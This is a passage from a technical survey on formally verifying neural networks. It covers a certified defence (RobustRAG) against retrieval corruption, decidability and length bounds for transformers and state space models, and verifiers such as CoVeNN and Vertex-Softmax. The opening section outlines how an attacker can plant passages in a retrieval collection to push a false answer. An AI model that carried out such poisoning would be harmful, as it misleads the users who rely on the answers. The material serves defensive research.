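The same idea works for text. Many chatbots and search tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up passages related to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. Anyone who can add a passage to the collection can try to plant a false answer. If the model receives all the passages at once, attention can let one bad passage influence how the model uses the others.

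*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduces RobustRAG, a defence that prevents this by dividing the passages into separate groups, having the model answer from each group alone, and then combining the answers. A corrupted passage can affect only its own group's answer. When the answers are short and can be counted as votes, the arithmetic is the same as for image features. With ten passages in ten groups, an attacker who controls one passage cannot overturn a lead of more than two votes, such as six to three.

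Combining the answers is harder for free text than for labels. Two correct answers may share few words, so counting them requires a way to decide which ones match. If another language model merged all the answers, a malicious answer could influence how that model treats the rest, which the isolation had prevented. The combination method therefore needs its own proof that a few bad answers can't decide the outcome.

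Isolation also loses information that depends on combining passages. Suppose someone asks where the director of a film was born, and one passage names the director while another gives the director's birthplace. The model can't answer from either passage alone, so it must say it doesn't know or rely on what it learned in training. Other defences keep the passages together for this reason. *RbFT* (2025) compares RobustRAG with several of them, including AstuteRAG, which tries to resolve conflicts between the passages and the model's own knowledge. These defences can connect two passages, but the voting argument no longer applies to them.

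Larger groups help a little. Sorting ten passages into five random pairs puts the two that belong together in the same pair one time in nine. The model could instead answer from each of the 45 possible pairs, but a corrupted passage appears in nine of them, so the winning answer needs a lead of more than 18 votes. If only one passage names the director and only one gives the birthplace, only one pair contains the evidence for the right answer. No defence could certify that answer anyway, because an attacker who rewrites the only passage with the birthplace removes the only evidence for it.

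Now suppose that five passages name the director and the other five give the birthplace. A model that reads all ten could tolerate one corrupted passage, since at least four good passages would remain for each fact. RobustRAG with one passage per group still produces no answer. If the groups are instead all possible pairs of passages, 25 of the 45 contain both facts. If the model answers correctly from those 25 and abstains on the rest, the right answer leads by 25 votes and the certificate holds. This takes 45 model calls for one question, and a question that depends on three passages would take 120.

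## Theorems on how much checks of short inputs can prove

A tester can also divide the work by length. The tester runs a model on every input up to some length $N$ and, if nothing goes wrong, concludes that longer inputs are safe too, since they consist of shorter pieces. This conclusion is valid only if inputs up to length $N$ show everything the model can do. For some classes of model, the tester can compute a sufficient $N$ from the model's size. For others, including an idealized kind of two-layer transformer, no formula for $N$ can exist.

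The theorems in this area treat a model as a recognizer, which reads a string of letters from a finite alphabet and outputs yes or no. The recognizer accepts a string if it outputs yes for that string.

### When short windows are enough

The strings *ab*, *abab*, *ababab* and so on form a language. A string belongs to it if it starts with *a*, ends with *b* and never has the same letter twice in a row. Each condition concerns at most two neighbouring letters, so a recognizer can slide a window two letters wide along the string and reject it if any window fails.

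Suppose a tester knows that a black box works in this way, but not which letter pairs it allows. The box is then a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. It needs four: one for the start of the string, one for each possible last letter, and one for a string that has already failed. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) proves that strings up to length $2c - 2$ are enough to identify an automaton with at most $c$ states. With four states the limit is length 6. There are 127 strings of *a*'s and *b*'s up to that length, counting the empty one, and the box's answers on them determine its answers on strings of every length.

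A short argument shows why there must be some limit. When two automata run side by side on the shortest string on which they disagree, no pair of states can come up twice, because cutting out the letters in between would give a shorter string on which they still disagree. There are at most $c^2$ pairs, so the string has fewer than $c^2$ letters. A more careful argument lowers the limit to $2c - 2$.

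The argument relies on a known limit on memory, not on locality. An automaton that checks whether a string has an even number of *a*'s isn't local, since changing any letter changes the answer. But it has only two states, so strings up to length 2 distinguish it from every other two-state automaton.

### From safety properties to emptiness

Many verification questions reduce to the emptiness problem, which asks whether a recognizer accepts any string at all. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives the example of a model that should accept a text only if a permitted value follows every key. A second recognizer can be built that accepts exactly those texts that the model accepts even though some key is not followed by a permitted value. The model is correct exactly when this second recognizer accepts nothing.

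Chen and colleagues prove that a class of models has a computable length bound exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two models in the class are equivalent. Given a bound, the algorithm compares the two models on every string up to that length. Given an algorithm that decides equivalence, one can compute the bound by listing all pairs of models of a certain size, discarding the equivalent pairs, and finding the shortest string that separates each remaining pair. The bound is the length of the longest of these strings. No algorithm decides equivalence for context-free grammars, which involve no neural network and describe nested structures such as the brackets in program code. These grammars therefore have no computable length bound.

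### A counter built from attention

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers with unique hard attention, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring position, taking the leftmost or the rightmost if several tie. It proves that emptiness and equivalence are EXPSPACE-complete for these models. In the worst case, a correct algorithm needs memory exponential in the model's size, and that much is always enough. The known algorithms take doubly exponential time.

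The proof makes attention check a counter. Consider strings of the form

$$0000\,x\,\#\;0001\,x\,\#\;0010\,x\,\#\;\cdots\;1111\,x\,\#.$$

At each #, one attention head finds the most recent earlier # and compares the binary numbers before the two symbols. The later number must be one larger, which means that, starting from the lowest bit, ones turn into zeros up to the first zero, which turns into a one, and the higher bits stay the same. The transformer also checks that the count starts at 0000 and ends at 1111. The shortest accepted string therefore has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. With 15 bits instead of four, the shortest accepted string has 32,768 blocks of 17 symbols, or 557,056 symbols, while the transformer grows only polynomially with the number of bits. A tester who tried every string of up to half a million symbols couldn't distinguish the 15-bit transformer from one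 that rejects everything.

So far, a fixed window two blocks wide would also work. Even when windows alone can define a language, its shortest string can be exponentially longer than the window.

The next step does need attention that chooses its target by content. The binary numbers run from 0 to $2^n - 1$ and then start again, so we can arrange the blocks in rows and use the binary numbers as column numbers. When the model reads a block in column 5, an attention head gives the highest score to earlier blocks with the same column number and picks the most recent, which is the block directly above, $2^n$ blocks back. The model can now compare every block with its left neighbour and the block above it. This is enough to check the work of a simple computer with $2^n$ memory cells, where each row holds the contents of the memory at one step.

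Bergsträßer and colleagues choose a computer that counts from zero to the largest number that fits in $2^n$ bits, so the shortest accepted string has at least $2^{2^n}$ rows. That minimum is 256 for $n = 3$, more than four billion for $n = 5$, and a 309-digit number for $n = 10$.

The result depends on finding the most recent match. If every head instead attends to the leftmost earlier match, the lookup always returns the first row, so the model can't compare each row with the one before. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that emptiness is then in NEXP, which researchers believe is an easier class.

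These models do have a computable length bound, because each can be translated into a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "an *a* comes directly before every *b*". The formula is at most exponentially larger than the transformer, and the shortest string that satisfies it is at most exponential in the formula's size. Checking every string up to a doubly exponential length is therefore always enough, but there are far too many such strings to test.

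Hard attention is also an idealization. Unique-hard-attention transformers can recognize everything that fixed-precision softmax transformers can, and more, so a problem that is hard for the larger class may be easier for the smaller one. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly softmax transformers can describe such languages.

### What happens without attention

A recurrent neural network reads a string one letter at a time and keeps a fixed number of values in memory. If it stores $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each, it is an automaton with at most $2^{kD}$ states, and its shortest accepted string has fewer than $2^{kD}$ letters. This bound is singly exponential, compared with doubly exponential for hard attention. A recurrent network for the language of rows must keep the whole previous row in memory, so it has to be exponentially larger than the transformer, which can use attention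 to retrieve any earlier part of the text.

State space models are a more recent alternative to transformers. Each layer updates a memory vector by

$$h_t = G(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + u(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input and the matrix $G$ determines how much of the old memory remains. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, prove that if such a model accepts anything, it accepts a string of length at most $2^{2Ldb}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the size of the memory vector and $b$ the number of bits per value. The proof is the cutting argument again. For a toy model with two layers, four dimensions and six bits, the bound is $2^{96}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$. Emptiness is PSPACE-complete if $G$ is a diagonal matrix that may depend on the input. This is provably easier than the problem for hard attention, but still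 intractable in general as far as anyone knows.

No algorithm can decide emptiness for state space models with unlimited precision. In Alsmann and Lange's proof, the input string spells out the steps of a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters that can run any program. One layer adds up the counters, the next recovers the machine's previous state and checks whether each step was allowed, and the last adds up the errors. The model accepts if there are no errors and the machine has halted, so deciding emptiness would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. The result also holds if the number of bits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

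This proof works even when $G$ is the same matrix for every input and the model has no attention, gates or experts. This kind of undecidability therefore doesn't require input-dependent routing. It appears in any sequence model that can keep unlimited exact counts and compare them.

### Why two-layer counting programs have no length bound

Softmax attention can average over the whole text, so it can compute what share of the tokens so far have some property. C-RASP is a small programming language for what transformers can do this way. A program counts the positions up to the current one that satisfy a condition, and compares weighted sums of these counts with constants. The conditions can themselves involve counts. Suppose *a* is an opening bracket and *b* a closing one. To recognize balanced brackets nested at most four deep, a program requires

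$$0 \le \#a - \#b \le 4$$

at every position, and $\#a = \#b$ at the end. This program has depth two, because it first counts brackets and then checks the result at all positions.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program accepts any string, even if the program has depth two. Hence any computable formula that turns a program's size into a test length gives too small a length for some programs. The same is true for two-layer transformers that round every value to a fixed number of bits except inside attention, where the precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. These transformers recognize exactly the same languages as C-RASP programs.

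The proof turns equations into strings. A Diophantine equation asks for whole-number solutions, and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has one. It's possible to break any of these equations into steps of the form $x = c$, $x + y = z$ and $x \cdot y = z$. Let the number of times a letter occurs stand for the value of the variable. Constants and sums are then easy, because a program can require $\#x = c$ or $\#x + \#y = \#z$. For products, use the strings

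$$x^n\,(z^n\,y\,Z^n\,Y)^m,$$

in which $z^n$ means $n$ copies of $z$, and the capital letters are separate letters that help with the checking. There are $n$ copies of $x$, $m$ of $y$ and $nm$ of $z$, as required. The string for $2 \cdot 3 = 6$ is

$$xx\;\,zzyZZY\;\,zzyZZY\;\,zzyZZY.$$

A counting program can't measure a single block directly, but it can check that $\#z - \#Z = \#x$ at every $y$ and that $\#z = \#Z$ at every $Y$. Together with simple rules for the order of the letters, these two conditions force every block to have length $n$. The program for the whole equation joins the strings for the separate steps with a dividing symbol and requires each variable to have the same count wherever it appears. It accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution.

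Even when an equation has a solution, the shortest string its program accepts can be very long. The smallest solution of $x^2 - 61y^2 = 1$ in positive whole numbers is $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$ and $y = 226{,}153{,}980$. The program for this equation is short, but the shortest string it accepts contains $x^2$ copies of one letter, which is more than $3 \times 10^{18}$.

Chen and colleagues had found computable bounds for one-layer C-RASP programs and for a restricted class of two-layer programs. For one layer, the necessary length grows at most with the square of the largest constant in the program. Their result is compatible with that of Yang and colleagues because the two-layer class doesn't allow added constants, such as the 4 in the bracket program, and Yang and colleagues prove that it can't recognize brackets with limited nesting.

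### What rounding changes

Real hardware also rounds inside attention. In a long enough text, the weight on a single token becomes too small to represent, so attention can count only up to some threshold. Yang and colleagues show that transformers with this kind of rounding recognize exactly the languages of C-RASP₊, the part of C-RASP in which all weights are positive. A C-RASP₊ program can check whether a text has at least 1,000 *a*'s, but not whether it has more *a*'s than *b*'s.

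If two of these programs or transformers differ, they differ on some string whose length is at most exponential in their size. The bound is tight, as the program $\#a = n$ shows. Writing $n$ in binary takes about $\log_2 n$ symbols, and the only string of *a*'s that the program accepts has length $n$. With a 20-bit constant, that string can be a million letters long. The upper bound comes from rewriting a program as a formula that only uses statements such as "some earlier position satisfied this condition". The formula can be exponentially longer than the program, but if any string satisfies it, then so does some string whose length is polynomial in the formula's size.

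Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give explicit formulas for the length, for softmax transformers with fixed precision and no positional encodings. As such a model reads a text, it adds entries to the store that attention draws on and never removes any. The automaton that describes its behaviour can therefore stay in a state or move on, but can't return to a state it has left. Now build an automaton that tracks two models at once and moves to a special state when they disagree. If a long string leads there, delete every letter that left the state unchanged. The remaining string still leads to the disagreement, and it is no longer than the longest chain of states. For two models of the same size, the length of this chain is at most

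$$C = \min\left\{\,2rLD\,q^{d+1} + 1,\; \binom{rL + s}{s}\right\},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the width of the model, $d$ the width of one attention head, $q$ the number of values that a stored number can take, $s$ the size of the alphabet and $r$ a constant that depends on the number format. If the two models agree on all strings up to length $C$, they agree everywhere.

This argument seems to extend to a mixture of experts that selects each token's experts from that token's vector alone. The experts would change what the model computes from the stored entries but wouldn't remove any. Such routing wouldn't make short tests less conclusive in principle, though the published theorem doesn't cover this case.

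For a language model, the formulas give input lengths far too long to test. With 32 layers, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 8-bit numbers and attention heads of width 64, both terms exceed $10^{100}$ even when $r$ is 1. Henry and colleagues write that their bounds predict how the necessary length grows, but do not yet give realistic numbers for particular models. If some heads attend only within a window of $W$ tokens, the first term applies with an extra factor of $WL + 1$, and the second no longer applies.

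### Fewer tests, but longer ones

Testing every string up to a given length is infeasible long before the length reaches such values. There are more than $2 \times 10^{15}$ strings of *a*'s and *b*'s with up to 50 letters. Henry and colleagues therefore also ask what random strings can establish. They prove that if two models disagree on at most a share $\epsilon$ of random strings up to length $K$, then they disagree on less than $3\epsilon$ at every greater length, provided that

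$$K \ge s\left(C + \ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon} + \sqrt{\ln^2\tfrac{1}{\epsilon} + 2C\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}}\right).$$

With a two-letter alphabet, $C = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, random strings of up to 78 letters are enough to limit disagreement to 3% at all lengths.

Shorter strings are much less informative. Each random letter moves the automaton on with a probability of at least $1/s$, until it reaches a state it can't leave. A string of 20 letters is certain to show the final behaviour only if all 20 are the right ones, which has a chance of about one in a million. With 40 letters the chance is at least 56%. Doubling the length in this way reduces the number of examples required by the formula for training data by a factor of about 590,000. Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on three kinds of task, such as detecting whether every letter of an alphabet has occurred, and tested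 them on strings five times as long as those in training. As predicted, a modest increase in the length of the training strings often helped more than a large increase in their number.

The guarantee covers only random strings. If a model misbehaves on one particular sequence of 30 letters, testing it on random strings would almost never reveal the problem, but an attacker who knew the sequence could trigger the misbehavior every time.

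Tests can also be ordered by the compressed length of their strings. A million *a*'s in a row, for example, make a long string with a very short description. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, describe strings using repeated blocks, with the number of repetitions written in binary. They prove that if two C-RASP₊ programs differ, they differ on a string whose compressed form has polynomial length in the size of the programs. The proof starts with a string that separates the programs and removes every loop from the corresponding automaton's run. Putting back a few kinds of loop, each repeated the right number of times, gives another string that separates them. Testing strings in order of compressed length therefore takes exponentially many tests instead of doubly exponentially many. Emptiness for C-RASP₊ programs is NP-complete,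 so in this sense it is no harder than exact verification of an ordinary feedforward network. However, turning a transformer into such a program can make it exponentially larger, and nobody knows whether a more compact translation exists.

The same analysis helps explain why transformers learn one counting task but not another in experiments. They learn to check whether a string has more than $k$ *a*'s, and do so correctly on strings longer than those in training. They fail to learn whether the number of *a*'s is even, including when that number can't exceed a limit such as 50. C-RASP₊ can express both tasks, but the program for the first needs only about $\log k$ symbols, while the program for the second has to list every even number up to the limit. Zetzsche and colleagues' bound on the necessary training data is therefore polynomial in $k$ for the first task and exponential for the second.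 Because this is only an upper bound, it is consistent with the failure but doesn't prove that the failure was inevitable.

### Tools that verify transformer programs

An undecidable problem can have many easy instances. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) built the first automatic verifier for C-RASP. It translates programs into Lustre, a language for control software in embedded systems, and replaces each count with a variable that increases by one whenever its condition holds. An existing tool, Kind 2, then tries to prove that two programs accept the same strings at every length, or to find a string on which they differ.

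The verifier can be used to simplify programs. A random search proposes a smaller program, Kind 2 checks whether it is equivalent to the original, and any counterexample guides the next round of the search. With a limit of 300 seconds, this succeeded for 15 of 18 test languages, and verification took between 10 and 91 seconds per language. Simplification worked for brackets nested up to two deep, but not for three or twelve. In another task, the search had to find a program that fitted labelled examples and accepted only strings allowed by a specification. It succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages.

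These proofs cover strings of every length, which testing cannot do, but they apply to programs that someone wrote or a search found. Jiang and colleagues note that existing translations from transformers to C-RASP start from idealized models and don't work on the weights that training produces. A proof about a program would extend to a trained model only if someone also proved that the two behave alike.

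### Finite contexts and trained weights

Deployed models accept inputs only up to some maximum length, so any question about their answers to a single input can in principle be decided by trying every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 100,000, there are about $10^{469{,}897}$ inputs of full length. Sälzer and colleagues show that for transformers with a limit of $n$ tokens, the problem is NP-complete when effort is measured relative to $n$, and NEXPTIME-complete when it is measured relative to the number of digits in $n$. Alsmann and Lange find that the problem is also NP-complete for state space models when measured relative to $n$. By this measure, attention, fixed recurrences and ordinary dense layers all lead to the same worst-case complexity class when the context length is fixed. The extra exponential that separates hard attention from recurrent networks appears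 only when inputs can be arbitrarily long.

A finite context doesn't make short tests reliable, though. The transformer with the 15-bit counter accepts no string shorter than 557,056 symbols, but its shortest accepted string fits within a context of a million tokens. A context limit also helps less when a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With no limit on these steps, transformers can carry out any computation, as *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows for softmax attention, and questions about their final answers become as undecidable as questions about arbitrary programs. The same is true of any system that can run arbitrary programs.

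All the hardness results concern verifiers that must give a correct yes or no for every model in a class. Sälzer and colleagues point out that these results don't rule out incomplete methods. A sound verifier that sometimes returns no answer can still prove useful properties of many transformers.

It is not known whether training ever produces anything like the large counters in these proofs. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence on whether transformers can learn such compact solutions as mixed. The theory of C-RASP does predict some of what trained models do. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found an algorithm that decides which languages recognized by finite automata C-RASP can express. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 150. Whether C-RASP can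 express a language matched the models' success on longer strings better than any earlier classification did. For example, the models did well on only one of two very similar languages, one built from the blocks ab and bbaa and the other from ab and aabb.

Good results on short inputs can also be misleading for less artificial tasks. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* cites experiments in which models with up to three billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but couldn't add 20-digit ones. After training on 30 digits, models could handle 60. Transformers that do generalize, for instance from 40 letters to 500, still get worse once the strings are long enough. But individual models can be much easier to check than the worst case in their class, so not every trained model needs impossibly long tests. For at least one small attention model, checks of short sequences are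 enough.

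## Verifiers that split the network or the input region

Some verifiers let the whole input vary and divide the work by splitting the network into pieces or the set of inputs into regions. Routing can't make either kind of division unsound, so the question is how much computation it adds.

### Proving one piece at a time

In the example of the car that stops for red lights, the word "red" connected the two proofs. Inside a network, only numbers pass from one layer to the next, often thousands of them. A two-step proof therefore needs a statement about those numbers that always holds for the first part's outputs and is strong enough to complete the proof for the second part.

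Write $\langle A, N, G \rangle$ for the claim that the outputs of $N$ satisfy $G$ whenever its inputs satisfy $A$. The rule for combining two proofs is then

$$\langle A, N_1, I \rangle \;\text{ and }\; \langle I, N_2, G \rangle \;\Rightarrow\; \langle A, N_2 \circ N_1, G \rangle.$$

The difficulty is finding the intermediate statement $I$. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automate the search with a program called CoVeNN. It runs on top of an existing verifier that uses bound propagation, which means computing, layer by layer, ranges that are guaranteed to contain every value the network can take on a set of inputs. CoVeNN works as follows:

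1. Cut the network into consecutive subnetworks, preferably where few numbers cross the cut, and make each piece as large as the underlying verifier can handle.
2. Use bound propagation to get a rough range for every neuron at each cut. If these ranges are enough to prove the property for the last piece, stop.
3. Otherwise, search for inputs that make each neuron at the cut as small or as large as possible. This gives a sampled range, which is usually too narrow to be a valid bound.
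4. For the neurons with the widest ranges, guess a range between the sampled one and the rough one.
5. Try to prove the guess. If this fails, the verifier still reports by how much it fell short, and widening the guess by that amount gives a range that it has proved.
6. Try the last piece again with the tighter ranges, and repeat for up to four rounds.

The guess for a neuron's lower limit is

$$L_{\text{guess}} = L_{\text{sample}} - F\,(L_{\text{sample}} - L_{\text{rough}}),$$

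where $F$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the upper limit works the same way. In an example adapted from theirs, the first subnetwork has two outputs, with rough ranges of −5 to 5 and −10 to 10. The second subnetwork fails its check with ranges that wide. Sampling only finds values from −2 to 2 and from −4 to 4, so with $F = 1/3$ the guesses are −3 to 3 and −6 to 6. The verifier can't prove these, but it can prove that neither output goes more than 1 beyond its guessed range. That establishes −4 to 4 and −7 to 7, and if the second subnetwork passes with these ranges, the property holds for the whole network. Sampling only suggests what to try, so a bad sample can waste time but can't make the result unsound.

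Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 robustness properties, 20 for each of seven networks. Four were residual networks, convolutional image classifiers with connections that skip layers. The other three were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a small code and then reconstruct it. The table shows how many of the 20 properties were proved for each network, with NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier.

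| Network | Layers | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, basic | 20 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | 14 | 45 | 95 |

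CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many properties as NeuralSAT alone. Another leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, proved 11 on its own and 59 as the engine inside CoVeNN. Most of the improvement came from needing less memory. The verifiers ran on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, which couldn't handle the deeper networks until they were cut into pieces. On the smallest residual network, where CoVeNN made no cut, it proved the same 11 properties as NeuralSAT. Refining the assumptions made a large difference for the autoencoders and the 18-block network, but none for the 12-block and 36-block ones.

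None of the seven networks contains attention or a mixture of experts, and ReLU is their only activation function. The proof rule would still hold for a transformer cut between two layers, but a useful $I$ would probably be harder to find. The natural place to cut an autoencoder is at the small code in the middle, whereas a transformer passes a full vector for every token through every layer. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of length 4,096, about four million numbers cross each cut. CoVeNN did best when it refined 128 neurons per round. With 64 it proved 83 properties, and with 256 it proved 91 or 92 because the extra work caused timeouts.

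Separate ranges also discard relations between neurons. If the first piece outputs the same number $x$ twice, and the second piece subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always 0. But if the intermediate statement only bounds each copy between −1 and 1, the verifier has to allow for any result from −2 to 2. Attention compares tokens with one another, so a cut that discards the relations between their vectors could lose a lot of precision.

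### Components for separate classes

Running CoVeNN's pieces in sequence reproduces the original network exactly. In their April 2026 study of decompositionality, Lee and colleagues instead split networks by output class, and the reassembled model can differ from the original. Language transformers largely kept their decision boundaries, but vision models often didn't.

The study is only partly relevant to the case against divide-and-conquer verification, because it didn't divide the input and compared the models only on sampled inputs. If two classifiers agree on 1,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of such inputs, but an attacker needs only one input on which they disagree. To extend a certificate from the reassembled model to the original, a verifier would have to prove that the two agree on every input in the certified set.

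### Splitting regions and activation patterns

Dividing by region works even when bound propagation is crude. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 that computes

$$f(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose we want to prove that the output is always positive. Each ReLU term can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so bounding them separately gives a minimum of −0.5, which is too low to prove this. The bound is loose because it doesn't account for the fact that the two terms are never large at the same time. If we split the region at 0, the second term is always 0 on the right half and the first term is always 0 on the left half. The output is therefore at least 0.5 on each half, so it is positive on the whole region.

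Branch and bound automates this procedure. The verifier computes a bound for the region, splits the region if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats this on each part until all of them pass or it finds a counterexample.

The verifier can split on the inputs or on the ReLU units. Splitting inputs works well if there are only a few. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, has five, and halving the range of each gives 32 regions. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving every range gives $2^{3072}$ regions. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on ReLU units, treating each as either on or off. An activation pattern records which units are on. With one hidden layer, the network computes

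$$f(x) = W_2\, D(x)\, (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Once the pattern is fixed, $D$ is constant and the network is an ordinary linear function plus a constant, which a linear program can check exactly.

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 such units each, so there could be as many as $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verifiers don't have to check each one, because many units stay on or off throughout a region and need no split, and a good bound can settle a huge number of patterns at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verification tools, run on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the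 limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of these problems originally took days to solve, and runs on others never finished.

### Is routing only more case-splitting?

In the formula above, the input selects the matrix $D(x)$, and therefore which weights affect the output. In that sense, every ReLU network is already a routed network, and verifiers have handled such networks for years. A router only adds more cases. If it chooses between two experts by comparing two linear scores, the border between the cases is flat, like the one where a first-layer ReLU unit switches on. On each side, the layer consists of one fixed expert, so a verifier can treat the two sides as separate problems.

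This argument is correct about soundness. Its account of how much computation verification takes fits expert selection better than attention, and even expert selection has a complication that ReLU networks lack.

Routing complicates splitting because the output jumps when the router switches experts. A ReLU unit causes no such jump when it switches on, so a small region produces a small range of outputs. Suppose expert 1 always outputs 1, expert 2 always outputs −1, and the next layer takes the absolute value, so the final output is always 1. In any region that contains both sides of the border between the experts, a verifier that keeps a single range for the expert layer must use −1 to 1, and so can't rule out a final output of 0. Halving the region doesn't help unless the cut falls exactly on the border, because otherwise one half still contains both sides. The verifier has to split on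 the router's choice, after which each case is trivial.

Using more than one expert per token makes the jump smaller. When one expert replaces another, the two have the same score and therefore the same share of the total weight. The output changes by that share times the difference between their outputs. If the share is 10%, the jump is a tenth of that difference.

The number of routing cases is ordinary by the standards of ReLU networks. Suppose that, within an input region, each of ten tokens could go to either of two sets of experts in each of 24 layers. That gives up to $2^{240}$ combinations, fewer than the possible activation patterns in an ACAS Xu network. But each case contains whole subnetworks with their own activation patterns, and a verifier can avoid checking the cases one by one only if it has good bounds on the router scores. Wang and colleagues designed CertMoE to certify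 mixtures of experts without relying on a fixed computation graph.

Some of the difficulty is practical. One benchmark in the competition contains learned database indexes, which predict where a record is stored. In the original design, a small network's output determines which of several other networks handles the second stage. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers found this "switch" inconvenient or unsupported for verification, so they removed the routing by training one larger network to replace the whole tree.

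Unlike a ReLU network, attention cannot be split into a finite number of cases in which it is linear. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input. If both equal $x$, the score is $x^2$, which is curved on every interval. The layer then multiplies the weights by the values, which also depend on the input. Splitting still helps, because the error of the standard bounds on a product is proportional to the product of the two intervals' widths, so halving both widths divides the error by four. If a property holds with some margin, a finite number of regions is enough in principle to prove it. But the verifier has to divide the ranges of many continuous quantities instead of fixing each ReLU as active or inactive. With 16 tokens and queries of length 64, a single attention head computes 256 scores, each the sum of 64 products.

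### Bounding attention with every token free to vary

Verifiers for attention therefore depend heavily on the quality of their bounds. They bound the output using the intervals for all the scores together, so they never need to check one token by itself.

Take three tokens whose scores can each lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The weight on the first token is smallest when its own score is −1 and the other two are 1, and largest in the opposite case:

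$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + 2e} \approx 0.063, \qquad \frac{e}{e + 2e^{-1}} \approx 0.787.$$

The same range holds for the other two tokens. Now let the tokens' values be −1, 3 and 5, and suppose we want to prove that their weighted average is positive. If we take the worst possible weight for each token separately, the bound is

$$0.787 \cdot (-1) + 0.063 \cdot 3 + 0.063 \cdot 5 \approx -0.28,$$

so the proof fails. But these weights add up to only about 0.91, and real attention weights always add up to 1.

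Two papers from May 2026 tighten the bounds on attention. One, by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, presents Vertex-Softmax, a method that finds the exact minimum average for such a set of intervals. It sorts the tokens by value, gives the lowest-valued ones their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest, and tries every cutoff between the two groups. In this example, the four cutoffs give an average of 2.33 when no token's score is raised, 0.07 when the first is raised, 1.25 when the first two are, and 2.33 when all three are. The minimum is 0.07, so the average is always positive.

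To see why this works, let $y = e^s$ for one token with score $s$ and value $c$, and hold the other tokens fixed. The average is then

$$\frac{c\,y + A}{y + D},$$

where $A$ and $D$ are constants. Its slope in $y$ never changes sign, so the minimum is at one end of the interval. That alone leaves $2^K$ combinations for $K$ tokens, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that sorting reduces them to $K + 1$. For 49 tokens, that means 50 candidates instead of more than 500 trillion.

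In a real network, the values vary along with the scores, so the verifier uses proven lower bounds on the values. The table compares the method with CROWN, a standard form of bound propagation that keeps linear functions of the input instead of plain ranges. All the models have a single attention layer. The full blocks add a skip connection and a small dense network after the attention layer, and those in the table have vectors of length 32 and four attention heads. For the full blocks, the verifier takes the better of the two bounds.

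| Task and model | Pixel change | Certified by CROWN | Certified with Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion items, full block | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion items, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
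| Fashion items, full block | 0.03 | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Grey photographs, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The digit rows give shares of correctly classified pictures, and the other rows give shares of all pictures. The fashion model classified 70.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the photograph model only 34.6%.

A better bound can certify more cases than extensive splitting. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also ran branch and bound on small attention models, allowing up to 600 seconds per problem. On one model with four tokens, branch and bound certified 50.0% of cases, while Vertex-Softmax certified 62.5%. Across the models in this comparison, branch and bound averaged 268 to 395 seconds per case, and Vertex-Softmax averaged less than a tenth of a second.

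The overall bound is loose even with an exact minimum for each position, partly because separate intervals ignore how scores and values change together. The verifier also adds up the worst cases for all positions, although there may be no single input that produces them all.

### Bounding the products inside attention

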